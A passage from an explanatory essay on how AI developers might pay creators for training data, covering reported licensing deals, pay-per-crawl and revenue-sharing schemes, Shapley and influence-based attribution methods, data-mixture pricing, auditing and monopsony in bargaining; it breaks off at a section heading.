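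### What have publishers charged for licences?

Voluntary deals are better evidence of what AI companies will pay for future use, though many of their terms are secret. In November 2024, HarperCollins gave some of its non-fiction authors the choice to license their books to an AI company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft. The three-year licence was worth $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher.

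In the worked example, the first three years account for about 56 percent of a book's value. At the same rate of decline, $5,000 for three years would equal about $9,000 for permanent use. That is much more than the settlement paid, but HarperCollins chose the books, and the buyer wanted them.

| Deal | Reported payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins, 2024 | $5,000 per title | Three years |
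| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | Five years |
| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Several years |
| Reddit's data licences, disclosed in 2024 | $203 million in total | Two to three years |

The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported the News Corp and *New York Times* figures. Amazon's payments were less than 1 percent of the *Times* company's 2024 revenue. The payments covered training and the display of summaries and extracts in products such as the voice assistant Alexa.

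Fixed payments for a limited period share the risk differently from a permanent fee or a royalty. The publisher knows its income for a few years and can ask for more at renewal if its work proves useful. But a model's parameters stay the same when the training licence expires, so the contract has to specify whether the developer may keep selling the model. A publisher that can only withhold new articles has less to bargain with at renewal, unless the developer needs those articles.

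Experts disagree about what the payments are for. Sag argues that several of the deals mainly buy reliable access to a database and the right to show retrieved articles. Reddit, for example, doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so its $203 million can't be a copyright fee. In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, Stratton (2025), a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, suspects that developers call their deals access agreements because a real market for training licences would weaken their fair use defence. Stratton counted about 50 publicly reported deals by early 2025.

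Sag is clearly right about Reddit, but the HarperCollins offer is harder to explain as payment for access, since a developer can buy and scan a printed book for a few dollars, as Anthropic did with millions. Microsoft would have been paying for permission, and perhaps for protection from lawsuits. For the news deals, we can't tell from a single total how much the buyer paid for old articles, new articles or legal safety. Smith (2025), general counsel of a trade group for news publishers, notes in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* that early announcements were vague about how developers would use the material, perhaps because the developers were still experimenting. Smith thinks the market needs time to test different contracts.

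### Payment by crawl, answer and subscription

Some newer schemes charge for each use. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began a private test of "pay per crawl" in July 2025. When an AI crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can reply with a price instead of the page. If the crawler's owner has agreed to pay, the crawler resends the request accepting the price, and Cloudflare delivers the page and handles the billing. Smith lists TollBit, a start-up that offers a similar paywall for bots, among the services that had appeared by January 2025.

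Both sides can count crawls, so there is little to audit. But if an AI company pays one cent to crawl an article and stores the text, it can use the text in 10,000 answers without paying again. The publisher has to guess the number of answers when it sets the price, just as it would with a one-off fee. Frequent crawling makes more sense for a page of live sports results than for a history of the Roman Empire.

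Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard for publishing a website's licensing terms in a form software can read. Its backers, including Reddit and Yahoo, introduced it in September 2025 and completed version 1.0 that December. A website can ask for a subscription, a payment per crawl or a payment each time a model uses its content in an answer. The standard makes it easier to state a price, but it can't force a crawler's operator to pay, and it can't track how an AI company uses the content internally.

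Other schemes divide the money that an AI product earns. ProRata, a start-up with its own AI search engine, uses only licensed material and promised publishers half of its revenue. Its software estimates how much each source contributed to an answer. Perplexity, another AI search company, began sharing advertising revenue in 2024 with publishers whose articles appeared in its answers. In August 2025 it announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription that would give publishers 80 percent of its revenue, and set aside an initial $42.5 million to pay them.

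A subscription doesn't charge users for each extra answer, so they have no reason to limit their use. If publishers receive 80 percent of a $5 monthly subscription, they share $4 per subscriber. A subscriber whose answers draw on 200 articles in a month pays publishers an average of 2 cents per article, while one whose answers draw on 2,000 pays 0.2 cents. Publishers therefore compete for a fixed amount of money, and a very popular article can reduce the payment for every other article.

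Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Publishers set terms for their articles, AI companies pay according to how much they use the articles, and Microsoft reports that use to the publishers. Smaller publishers can sell their work without negotiating separately with each AI company, but they depend on records kept by Microsoft, which is itself a large buyer of their work.

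### Does a royalty encourage new work?

A one-off payment for old books does little to encourage new ones unless authors expect similar payments again. Italian composers wrote more operas once the law let them charge for repeat performances, which offers some support for royalties. But the law also gave them more money and more control, so the increase doesn't show that royalties work better than one-off fees of the same value.

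Royalties for retrieval reward new work most directly in subjects where people keep asking about recent events. A newspaper that reports on a council meeting gets paid when a chatbot uses the report the next morning. Publishers would also learn which subjects people ask about. Lanier similarly says people might create material that barely exists yet, such as interactive virtual worlds, if AI companies paid them for it.

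A royalty encourages publishers to produce more of whatever the contract pays for. If each retrieved document earns a cent, a publisher can earn more by splitting one good article into five short ones. It might also write for common questions and neglect an investigation that few people will search for but that could lead to a change in the law. A fixed yearly payment gives editors more freedom to choose what to publish, but the publisher receives the same amount even if it produces less, at least until the contract is up for renewal.

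Revenue sharing can even speed up the replacement of human work. Shutterstock, the stock-image company, created its Contributor Fund in 2022 to pay photographers and artists a share of what it earns by licensing their work for AI training. Each person's share depends on how much of their work is in the datasets it sells. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform partly inspired by this fund. The platform sells pictures by two creators, one better than the other, along with AI pictures based on both creators' work.

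If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to keep the price of human pictures low so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay, because she would take her data with her if she left. If the platform shares its AI revenue, she will stay even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform then raises the price of human pictures, and her sales fall to zero as more customers switch to AI pictures that are no better or cheaper than before.

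Both creators still earn more than they would without compensation. Total value also rises because AI pictures match customers' tastes more closely, but customers are worse off. The result depends on the platform needing the weaker creator's data and losing it when she leaves, which is less plausible for a company that can train on billions of pictures from elsewhere. The model also assumes that the quality of each creator's work is fixed, but a real photographer who no longer sells pictures and gets an equal share of AI revenue whatever she uploads might stop taking much care over new ones.

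## Can the contribution of a single source be measured?

A royalty on training would have to rely on an estimate of how much each book or photograph contributed. Researchers call this kind of estimate "attribution", but they use the word for several different things.

The publisher of a medical textbook in a chatbot's training data might want to know how much the book improved the chatbot in general, or how much it contributed to one answer about aspirin. Both questions are about cause, because they depend on what would have happened if the developer had left the book out. Finding a passage in the book that resembles the answer doesn't establish cause, since the chatbot could have learned the wording from a website that quoted the book. The answer could also depend heavily on the book without using any of its words.

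*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as "still largely unsolved" and adds that people want it for different reasons. An author who wants recognition needs the chatbot to name the book, but one who wants money might accept a share of the fees from a blanket licence without knowing which answers used the book.

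### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The most direct way to measure a contribution is to train the model again without the source. If v is the value of a model trained on a given set of sources, the leave-one-out value of source i is:

v(all sources) − v(all sources except i)

Suppose A and B are medical textbooks. A model trained on either one alone scores 60 points more on a medical test than a model trained on neither. The books overlap, so a model trained on both scores 100 points more, not 120. Removing either book from the pair lowers the score by 40 points, so each has a leave-one-out value of 40. These values add up to 80, so neither book gets credit for the other 20 points, even though they also came from the books.

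Leave-one-out values can also add up to more than the sources are worth together. If A contained only exam questions and B only the answers, each might be worth 10 points alone, and the two together 100. Removing either would then lose 90 points, so their leave-one-out values would total 180.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both problems. It is a source's average added value over all the orders in which a developer could combine the sources:

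φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of sources that come before i. If A comes first, it adds 60 points and B adds 40. If B comes first, the numbers are reversed. Each book therefore gets 50, and the two values add up to 100. The books of questions and answers also get 50 each.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties. It divides the whole value among the sources, gives equal amounts to sources that contribute equally, and gives nothing to a source that never makes a difference. It also adds up across tests, so a book worth 50 points on a medical test and 10 on a law test is worth 60 on both together. Many researchers call the result fair for these reasons. But the rule ignores what a source cost to produce, so a book that took ten years to write gets the same as an equally useful book that took a month.

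### How copying a source changes the result

Now suppose the owner of A adds an exact copy of A to the collection as a separate source. The copy contains nothing new, so all three sources together are still worth 100.

| Order | Added by A | Added by the copy | Added by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, copy, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, B, copy | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Copy, A, B | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Copy, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
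| B, A, copy | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| B, copy, A | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 26.7 | 26.7 | 46.7 |

A and its copy now both have a leave-one-out value of zero, because removing either one leaves the model with the other. Only B gets any credit, and its 40 points are less than half of the total.

The Shapley value handles the copy better, but the owner of A now gets 53.3 points instead of 50, and the owner of B loses the difference. More copies would increase the gain. If A's owner has k identical files, B's owner gets 40 + 20/(k + 1) points and A's owner gets the rest. With nine files, B's owner gets 42 and A's owner gets 58. A's owner can't get more than 60 in this example, because B always adds at least 40.

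Copying can be honest, as when hundreds of newspapers print the same story from a news agency. A leave-one-out payment would give each newspaper nothing for the story, even if the model learned something important from it.

### Why exact values are out of reach

An exact Shapley value requires a model for every possible combination of sources, which means 2ⁿ models for n sources. Five sources need 32 models, and 20 sources need about a million. For the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement, the number of models would have more than 145,000 digits.

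Sampling reduces the work. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a method that adds sources one at a time in random order and records how much each improves the model. Later sources tend to add less, so the software stops when the improvements become negligible and counts the rest as zero. But even one random order of 1,000 sources could require hundreds of training runs, and a reliable estimate requires averaging the results from many orders.

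Randomness in training makes small contributions even harder to measure. If a developer trains twice on the same text, the two models differ slightly because of random choices, such as the order of the passages. If this variation were 1,000 times as large as the effect of one novel, the developer would need millions of training runs to detect that effect.

### Estimating contributions without retraining

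Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a source's contribution with only one or a few training runs. Most of these methods use gradients. The gradient of a passage is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how much the model's error on that passage would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, so if two passages have similar gradients, training on one also reduces the error on the other.

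Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, apply this idea while the model is training. The developer first chooses some test passages. At each step, the software compares the gradient of every training passage in use with the gradient of the test passages, and estimates how much that training passage reduced the error on the test. It then adds up the estimates from all the steps:

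φ(z) ≈ sum over steps of [η × (g(test) · g(z))]

In this formula, z is the training passage, g is a gradient and η is the size of the step. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. For example, if a model has two parameters, the step size is 0.01, the test gradient is (2, −1) and a training passage has the gradient (3, 1), the product is 6 − 1 = 5, so the passage reduces the error by about 0.05. A passage with the gradient (−1, 2) increases the error by about 0.04.

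Each training step changes the model so little that the combined effect of several passages is nearly the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value for one step then follows directly from the formula, so there is no need to test every combination of passages. But this version gives full credit to each of two identical passages in the same step. A more accurate version includes the interaction between passages, so a passage gets less credit when others in the step are similar to it.

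Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a public collection of text called the Pile with the copyrighted material removed. The simple version took about as long as ordinary training, and its estimates of the change in error at a single step were usually within 10 percent of the true change. The more accurate version took about twice as long as ordinary training, and its estimates were usually within 4 percent.

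About 16 percent of the training texts had negative values under the more accurate version of the method, meaning that they made the model worse on the test passages. When the researchers retrained the model without these texts, it needed about 25 percent fewer steps to reach the same error. This shows that the method can find a large group of harmful texts, but not that the value of any one text equals the effect of leaving it out, because a model that skipped a text early in training would also learn differently from everything that followed.

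The main difficulty for royalties is that the developer has to choose the test passages before training, whereas customers ask their questions afterwards. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model at intervals during training and estimating values from them later. The method also assumes a simpler training procedure than most developers use, though the researchers found it still worked well as an approximation.

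Influence functions work with the finished model, so they can be applied to any answer. They estimate how the model would have changed if the developer had given a training passage slightly more or less weight:

influence of z on an answer ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

H, called the Hessian, records how the gradient for each parameter depends on every other parameter. Its inverse, H⁻¹, corrects for how the model would have adjusted to the change. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries, far too many to store. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a 2023 paper by Anthropic researchers, replaced H with a much smaller approximation and applied the method to models of that size.

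They still had to compute gradients for a huge number of training passages. To save time, they processed many questions together and considered only passages that shared distinctive words with the question or answer. This filter could exclude a source that influenced the answer but used different words. They also found that a passage's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. Under a royalty based on these scores, a newspaper that wrote "the mayor of Springfield is Jane Smith" might earn money from an answer, while a rival that wrote "Jane Smith is the mayor of Springfield" might earn almost nothing.

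Influence scores also may not match the results of actual retraining. *Influence functions*, an online explanation of the method, lists three reasons: the calculation starts from the trained model instead of from scratch, keeps the new model close to the old one, and assumes that training has fully settled, which it usually hasn't. These differences matter more to an author whose payment depends on the score than to a researcher looking for mislabelled examples.

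A third approach, TRAK, treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters. It compresses each passage's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, so that comparisons take less computation, and averages the results over several models trained on different parts of the data. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) checked the method by training other models on random parts of the data and comparing their real outputs with TRAK's predictions. They tested it on image classifiers, models that match images to text, and language models such as BERT and mT5, all much smaller than a modern chatbot. Wang, Mittal and colleagues left TRAK out of their comparison because it required too much computation even for training GPT-2 on the Pile.

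These methods can help a developer clean its data or study what a model has learned, but none has a record of correctly pricing a single book in a modern training corpus. Sag is therefore right to doubt, at least for now, that payments for training can be based on the influence of individual works.

### Finding similar text

Some tools search the training data for text that matches an answer. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, highlights long word-for-word matches between an answer from one of the institute's models and that model's training data. A search takes seconds because the software looks up words in an index and doesn't estimate what caused the answer.

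Searching the training data for text that matches a model's output is useful for finding plagiarism or the origin of a quotation, but less useful for dividing money among sources. If 400 websites contain the same sentence, the search finds all of them but doesn't show which ones influenced the output. It also misses ideas that the model expresses in new words.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues showed how large the difference can be. They took a Wikipedia article about musicians joining a band from the training data and used GPT-4 to write new texts that resembled it to varying degrees. For each new text, they ranked about 320,000 training texts by their estimated contribution. In the table, 1 means the Wikipedia article had the highest estimated contribution.

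| New text | Rank by in-run Shapley value | Rank by influence function | Rank by matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 2 |
| Different story on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

The last new text was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. It shared hardly any distinctive words with the article, yet the article ranked in the top 0.1 percent by both gradient-based methods. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that owners should receive some payment even for answers that don't resemble their work. But a high rank is weak evidence of a large contribution. On average, more than 100 other texts ranked above the article, and each of them may have contributed very little.

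Word matching may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's researchers found that in larger models, the passages that most influenced an answer were related to it more abstractly, whereas in a smaller model they more often just shared words with it.

### A royalty based on the Shapley value

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, turned the Shapley value into a rule for paying royalties. They begin with an answer or image that the AI system has already produced. They then ask how likely a model trained on a smaller set of sources would have been to produce the same thing. The value of a set of sources S is:

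v(S) = log [p(output, with S) ÷ p(output, with public-domain data only)]

The rule calculates each owner's Shapley value from these numbers, replaces any negative values with zero, and divides the money in proportion.

Suppose Ana's paintings alone would make an image 8 times as likely, Ben's alone would make it 4 times as likely, and both together would make it 16 times as likely. If we measure the value of each set by its base-2 logarithm, the values are 3, 2 and 4. Ana adds 3 if she comes first and 2 if she comes second, so her Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Ben's is 1.5. If a customer pays $1 for the image and the developer passes on 30 cents in proportion to these values, Ana gets about 19 cents and Ben gets about 11 cents.

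Wang, Deng and colleagues tested the rule on small groups of owners. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on a large art collection that excluded Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then trained it further on every combination of the four. The artist whose style an image resembled received the largest share, and when an image mixed several styles, several artists received payments. The researchers got similar results with the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google.

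They also used a language model with 410 million parameters and treated five collections of text as if each had a single owner. For a passage in the style of a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and a collection of full medical papers also had a high value. Wikipedia had a small positive value, while the proceedings of the European Parliament, which include a lot of text in languages other than English, had a negative one.

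These results are sensible, but the researchers already knew which source should get the largest share, and none of the experiments had more than five owners. Wang, Deng and colleagues expect the rule to work best with a handful of owners who each have enough material to make a clear difference. They suggest calculating shares for a sample of answers and applying the average to all of the revenue. This would save computing time but wouldn't make the share of a single novel any less noisy.

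The rule can also pay people who contributed almost nothing. When the researchers asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which were not in any of the four brands' collections, the rule divided the money almost equally among the four. Wang, Deng and colleagues see this as a sign that the rule doesn't favour anyone unfairly. But because the rule divides each contribution by the total, four similarly tiny contributions still become shares of about 25 percent each. If a developer paid out a fixed percentage of its revenue this way, Starbucks would earn money when someone generated a Coca-Cola logo. A rule that used the size of each contribution, and not just its share of the total, could pay less when copyrighted work makes little difference.

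Another weakness is that the probability of the model producing an answer is a poor measure of what the customer valued in it. Someone may pay for an answer because of a single fact, such as the safe dose of a drug. That fact might take up three words, while most of the calculation concerns how likely the model was to produce the other 200 words.

The researchers also considered how much the developer should keep, by adding it to the calculation as another contributor, without which the sources are worth nothing. For the two textbooks in the earlier example, the developer would get 53.3 points and each book 23.3. If the sources didn't overlap, the developer would get exactly half. If there were 99 textbooks and any one of them were enough, the developer would get 99 percent. The calculation therefore rewards the developer for being the only developer. It leaves out what the developer spent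 on computers and engineers, as well as rival developers that could have used the same books.

A similar approach could work where owners sell data directly. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, describes a market in which annotators sell examples to AI developers at prices based on the examples' measured contributions. This pricing raised annotators' earnings in tests with open-source language models on mathematics and medical questions. A developer can measure a batch of new examples before deciding on a price, which is much harder to do for a book already in a huge corpus.

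### Counting tokens and retrieved documents

A developer could avoid these calculations by paying for each token of training text. Token counts are easy to produce and verify, but length is a poor guide to value. In Wang, Mittal and colleagues' experiment, scientific papers accounted for a far larger share of the value for a mathematical text than of the training data. General web pages helped at the start of training, when the model was learning basic language, but their measured value soon fell below zero and then settled near zero. Paying by length would also encourage people to pad their writing.

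Retrieval logs are better evidence of a source's contribution. Quartz (2026) reports that some publishers already receive payments when AI systems fetch their articles in real time. But three of the five articles a model retrieves may have no effect on its answer, or the model might have given the same answer from its training alone.

Measuring how much an article in the prompt contributed to an answer takes little compute, unlike measuring its contribution to training, because the developer can remove the article and generate the answer again without changing the model. With five articles, an exact Shapley calculation needs only 32 versions of the prompt. The developer could run these tests on a small sample of answers and use the results to adjust the payment for each fetch. If two articles contain the same fact, the Shapley value would divide the credit between them, while removing one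 article at a time (leave-one-out) might give neither any credit.

### Setting prices from the data mixture

Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, agree that existing methods of valuing data are impractical. They propose using two kinds of information that developers already produce. Scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, would determine the total payment. The data mixture, which is the proportions in which a developer combines text from different kinds of source, would determine how to divide it.

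Suppose news makes up 1 percent of the text a developer has collected, and social media comments make up 20 percent. After some tests, the developer chooses a training mix that is 5 percent news and 10 percent comments. News now has five times its original share, and comments have half of theirs. One could conclude that a word of news is worth ten times as much to the developer as a word from a comment.

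To set the total, suppose 1 percent more data improves the product by 0.3 percent, while 1 percent more of every input, including computing power, improves it by 1 percent. A standard economic calculation would then credit data with about 30 percent of the product's value. But scaling laws usually predict a model's error, and the same reduction in error can be worth a lot or very little to customers. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists estimating data's contribution to production as an unsolved problem.

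Weyl and Castro Fernandez say that documents from a lawsuit against Anthropic show that industry leaders have known about cheap methods of measuring a source's contribution since at least 2021. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes what is apparently one of these documents, an internal memo that proposed giving data producers a share of a model's profits in proportion to their contributions. Glide Publishing Platform's *AI firms and paying for content revisited* attributes the memo to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but RadicalxChange says that the author is unknown and that Amodei was one of three people at the company who wrote notes in the margins. The memo shows that Anthropic's leaders discussed profit sharing, but measuring each producer's contribution is harder than proposing to pay for it.

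Data mixtures contain information about the value of the data, because developers choose them carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), for example, researchers at Apple and Sorbonne University train several small models on different mixtures, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the best mixture for a much larger model.

But the best mixture depends on what the developer wants. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the best mixture as the one that minimises a weighted average of the model's errors on different subjects, for a given model size and amount of training. A developer that cares more about programming will give less weight to errors on news, so the price of the same newspaper archive would fall.

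The weight also depends on how much text exists. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, an Apple study of more than 2,000 training runs, finds that developers can usefully repeat scarce text 15 to 20 times. Even with 20 repetitions, an archive of 1 billion tokens would make up only 0.2 percent of a training run of 10 trillion tokens, however good it was.

There is a more basic problem, which a simple formula makes clear. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) assumes that the improvement from source i is:

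aᵢ + bᵢ log(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the computing power the developer uses to train on that source. The total improvement is largest when the developer divides its computing power in proportion to the b's. If b is 3 for news and 1 for medical papers, the best split is 75 percent for news and 25 percent for medical papers.

The a's have no effect on this split. With 100 units of computing power and both a's at zero, news adds about 13 points and medical papers add about 3. If a is 10 for medical papers, they also add about 13 points, but the best mixture is still 75 to 25. The mixture depends on how much the developer gains from training a little more on each source, not on how much it would lose without the source. A model may quickly learn the essential facts in a small medical archive and then gain little from more training on it. The archive would then get a low weight even if the model were useless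 to doctors without it.

An economist might defend the mixture by pointing out that market prices usually reflect the value of one more unit. Water is essential, but it is cheap because another litre is rarely worth much. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to imitate a competitive market price, but less convincing if the aim is to pay sources for everything they contributed or to ensure the medical archive can cover its costs.

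The formula also assumes that the value of one source doesn't depend on the others. But Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, found that different kinds of text help or hinder each other, and their predictions improved when they accounted for these effects. They then trained models on the mixtures they expected to be best and worst, and the models ranked as predicted. Results like these could improve the prices, but the prices would then change whenever a developer added a new source.

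Finally, a mixture covers broad categories, such as news or books, so it can't be used to distinguish a good novel from a bad one. RadicalxChange accepts this and argues that it is enough to divide the money fairly among kinds of contributors. A collective fund like the one in Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) would still need a way to divide each category's money among individual creators.

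### Gaming the measurements

People respond to any measure that determines their pay. An owner who knows that copies raise the Shapley value can submit the same work several times. Developers routinely remove exact duplicates, but AI tools can now produce a hundred paraphrases of an article for almost nothing. Wang, Deng and colleagues warn that owners might also add public-domain or AI-generated pictures to make their collections seem more valuable.

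Owners can gain by merging as well. Suppose three owners have one archive each. One archive alone is worth nothing, any two together are worth 60, and all three together are also worth 60. Each owner gets a Shapley value of 20. If two of them merge, the combined company gets all 60 and the remaining owner gets nothing, although the texts haven't changed.

Another problem is that data owners usually know better than buyers what it costs them to collect and share their data. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that payments based on leave-one-out or Shapley values don't give owners enough reason to report these costs truthfully, so a buyer may end up with data from the wrong sellers. The data intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose would face similar problems if it based its payments on estimated contributions.

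Developers can cheat too. A company that owes newspapers a share of its revenue could measure contributions with a test of mostly programming questions. If prices depended on the data mixture, the company could use slightly less news than would be ideal, or move some news articles into a lower-priced category.

### Who could check the results?

Rightsholders can't check a developer's calculations without knowing what it trained on. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) asked the court to conceal the names, sources and contents of its datasets, and described its approach to acquiring data as one of its most closely guarded trade secrets. In its *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (January 2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to conceal some older figures, including the scale of the training data, because they were out of date.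 But it allowed the company to keep secret the breakdown of its training tokens, the kind of information mixture pricing would need.

Disclosure alone would not get creators paid. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examines 73 publicly known data deals and finds that most of the value went to companies that collect or distribute other people's work, while the documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. A correct estimate of a novel's contribution would do little for its author if the publisher kept the money.

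Developers could share their records with an independent auditor without publishing them. The auditor might be an accounting firm, a court-appointed expert or a collective management organisation, as long as it had technical staff and neither side could choose it alone. To check retrieval, it could compare the developer's logs with publishers' logs and regenerate a sample of answers with some articles removed. To check training, it would need the list of sources, the share of each in the training data, and the tests the developer used to measure contributions.

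The auditor couldn't afford to retrain the largest models, but it could train small ones with and without a whole category, such as news, and check whether the results roughly matched the developer's figures. Apple and Sorbonne have predicted the results of large models from small ones, which suggests that this could work for broad categories. It wouldn't work for a single novel, because any difference between the models trained with and without it would be mostly due to chance.

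## Would individual bargaining give creators a fair and efficient price?

The owner of a novel and an AI developer can agree on a price even if nobody can measure what the novel adds to a model. The developer only has to expect the novel to be worth more than the fee, and the owner only has to prefer accepting the fee to refusing it.

### The case for clear rights

Ronald Coase made the best-known argument for bargaining in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If the law clearly defines who owns a right, and bargaining costs nothing, the right ends up with whoever values it most. According to Dai and colleagues, supporters of strong copyright apply this to AI, arguing that once creators have a clear right over training, they and the AI companies will agree on a price wherever a licence benefits both.

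In the earlier example, training on a book was worth $20,000 to a developer and cost the author $15,000 in sales, so an author who owned the right to license training would sell it. If the law instead lets the developer train without permission, the author would pay at most $15,000 to prevent it, which is too little for the developer to accept. The developer trains on the book either way, so the law affects only who gets the money. This applies only to existing books, because an author who expects no fee may not write a new one unless the developer orders it in advance.

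*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) gives another reason to let people own their data. It studies data that people produce by using a product, such as the driving records from a Tesla. Many companies could train on the same records at once. But a carmaker that owns the records may hoard them, because rivals could use them to take its customers. Drivers don't have that worry and can sell the same records to both Tesla and Waymo.

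In a simple version of Jones and Tonetti's model, output per worker rises with the amount of data raised to a power, η. If η is 0.1, a company that gets ten times as many records produces about 26 percent more, even before its extra sales generate more data. In most of the cases they simulated, people were better off when consumers owned the data, and the outcome was often close to the best possible. Consumers still sold less data than was ideal, because the price didn't reflect the data's full value to society.

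Books differ from driving records in two ways. First, drivers produce records without trying, while the price of a book also has to encourage someone to write it. Second, Jones and Tonetti deliberately assume that consumers can't commit to selling to only one company, since otherwise Coase's argument might apply and it wouldn't matter who owned the data at first. Copyright owners can make that commitment by signing an exclusive licence, so a publisher might withhold an archive from most developers, much as a carmaker would withhold its driving records.

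### One buyer and many creators

The usual objection to Coase is that developers can't negotiate with millions of people. Dai and colleagues show that bargaining with a single buyer can fail even without that problem.

In their model, users want the best possible answer to a question, X. Each creator produces a work that comes close to X but contains two kinds of error:

s = X + βη + ε

Here s is the work and ε is the creator's own error, which tends to shrink with effort. The term η is a bias that many creators share, such as a fashionable plot or a common prejudice, and β measures how closely a creator follows it. β is near zero for an original creator and high for an imitator.

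A single AI company buys all the works and combines them into an estimate of X. Its revenue depends on how precise that estimate is. The company offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and the creators then decide how much effort to put in. Each additional unit costs them more than the last.

Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort adds $100 to the company's revenue, and h units of effort cost the creator $5 × h². The creator keeps working until one more unit would cost more than the company pays for it, so the creator supplies 5 units at a price of $50 per unit and 10 units at $100.

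| | Price of $50 | Price of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Units of effort | 5 | 10 |
| Company's added revenue | $500 | $1,000 |
| Payment to the creator | $250 | $1,000 |
| Cost to the creator | $125 | $500 |
| Company's profit | $250 | $0 |
| Creator's profit | $125 | $500 |
| Total profit | $375 | $500 |

The company does best paying $50 a unit. To get a sixth unit, it would have to pay $60 for each of the six, which would raise its total payment from $250 to $360. It would pay an extra $110 for a unit worth $100, even though the unit would cost the creator only $55 to produce. This is monopsony, in which one buyer can push down the price it pays. The creator agrees to the deal and gains from it, but produces half as much as would be best for the two of them together.

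A low price reduces effort only on new work. For a book that already exists, it just moves money from the author to the company, unless it changes what authors expect to earn from the next one.

In a January 2026 draft of their study, Dai and colleagues attributed the underinvestment to similarity between works. If two creators write similar things, a sale by one also gives the buyer part of what the other offers, which pushes prices down. They dropped that explanation in the July version because the buyer already allows for the overlap when it sets prices, so similarity alone doesn't cause the underinvestment. The buyer's market power causes it, and similarity only determines which creators lose most.

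### Why original creators lose most

Dai and colleagues find that the company cuts original creators' effort by the largest proportion, which they call the "originality penalty". One might have expected the company to treat these creators relatively well, since scarce things usually fetch a high price.

Each unit of an original creator's effort adds the same value, v, however much the creator has already done. If one more unit costs the creator ch, where h is the amount of effort so far and c is a constant, the best amount of effort for society is where v = ch. Buying one more unit also raises the price the company pays for the others, so it adds 2ch to the company's bill. The company therefore stops buying where v = 2ch, at half the best amount.

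Imitators repeat each other, so the value of an extra unit of their work falls quickly as they produce more. In a very large market of identical imitators, that value is roughly k/h², where h is effort and k is a constant. The best amount of effort is where k/h² = ch, with c also constant, but the company stops where k/h² = 2ch. This halves h³, so effort falls only to about 79 percent of the best amount.

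For example, the first report of a council vote is valuable, but the twentieth adds almost nothing, so society wouldn't want reporters to put much effort into repeating the story. The company can't save much by cutting that effort further, and if it cut too far, it would lose information it needs. An original investigation calls for far more effort, so the company has more to gain by holding the price down.

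The company may still pay original creators more per unit of effort than it pays imitators, but the original creators' effort falls further short of what would be best. For example, an investigator who should put in 10 units puts in 5, while an imitator who should put in 1 puts in about 0.8. Some imitators may even put in too much effort, because the company buys from them to make up for what it isn't getting from others.

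The result fits some kinds of work better than others. "Closer to X" has a clear meaning for medical advice or a mathematical proof. For a bedtime story, X has to be whatever a particular user would like best, and readers often value a novel for reasons that no best answer captures. The company must also be able to observe effort and pay for it. Dai and colleagues suggest measures such as software tests for code or detailed reviewer scores, but similar measures for a novel would be much cruder.

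The assumption of a single buyer is even more important. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all paid for content, and a newspaper can sell the same article to each of them. Competition between them should raise the price. But it may not remove the problem, because every company that uses the article benefits from the reporter's extra effort and would prefer the others to pay for it.

### The curse of precision

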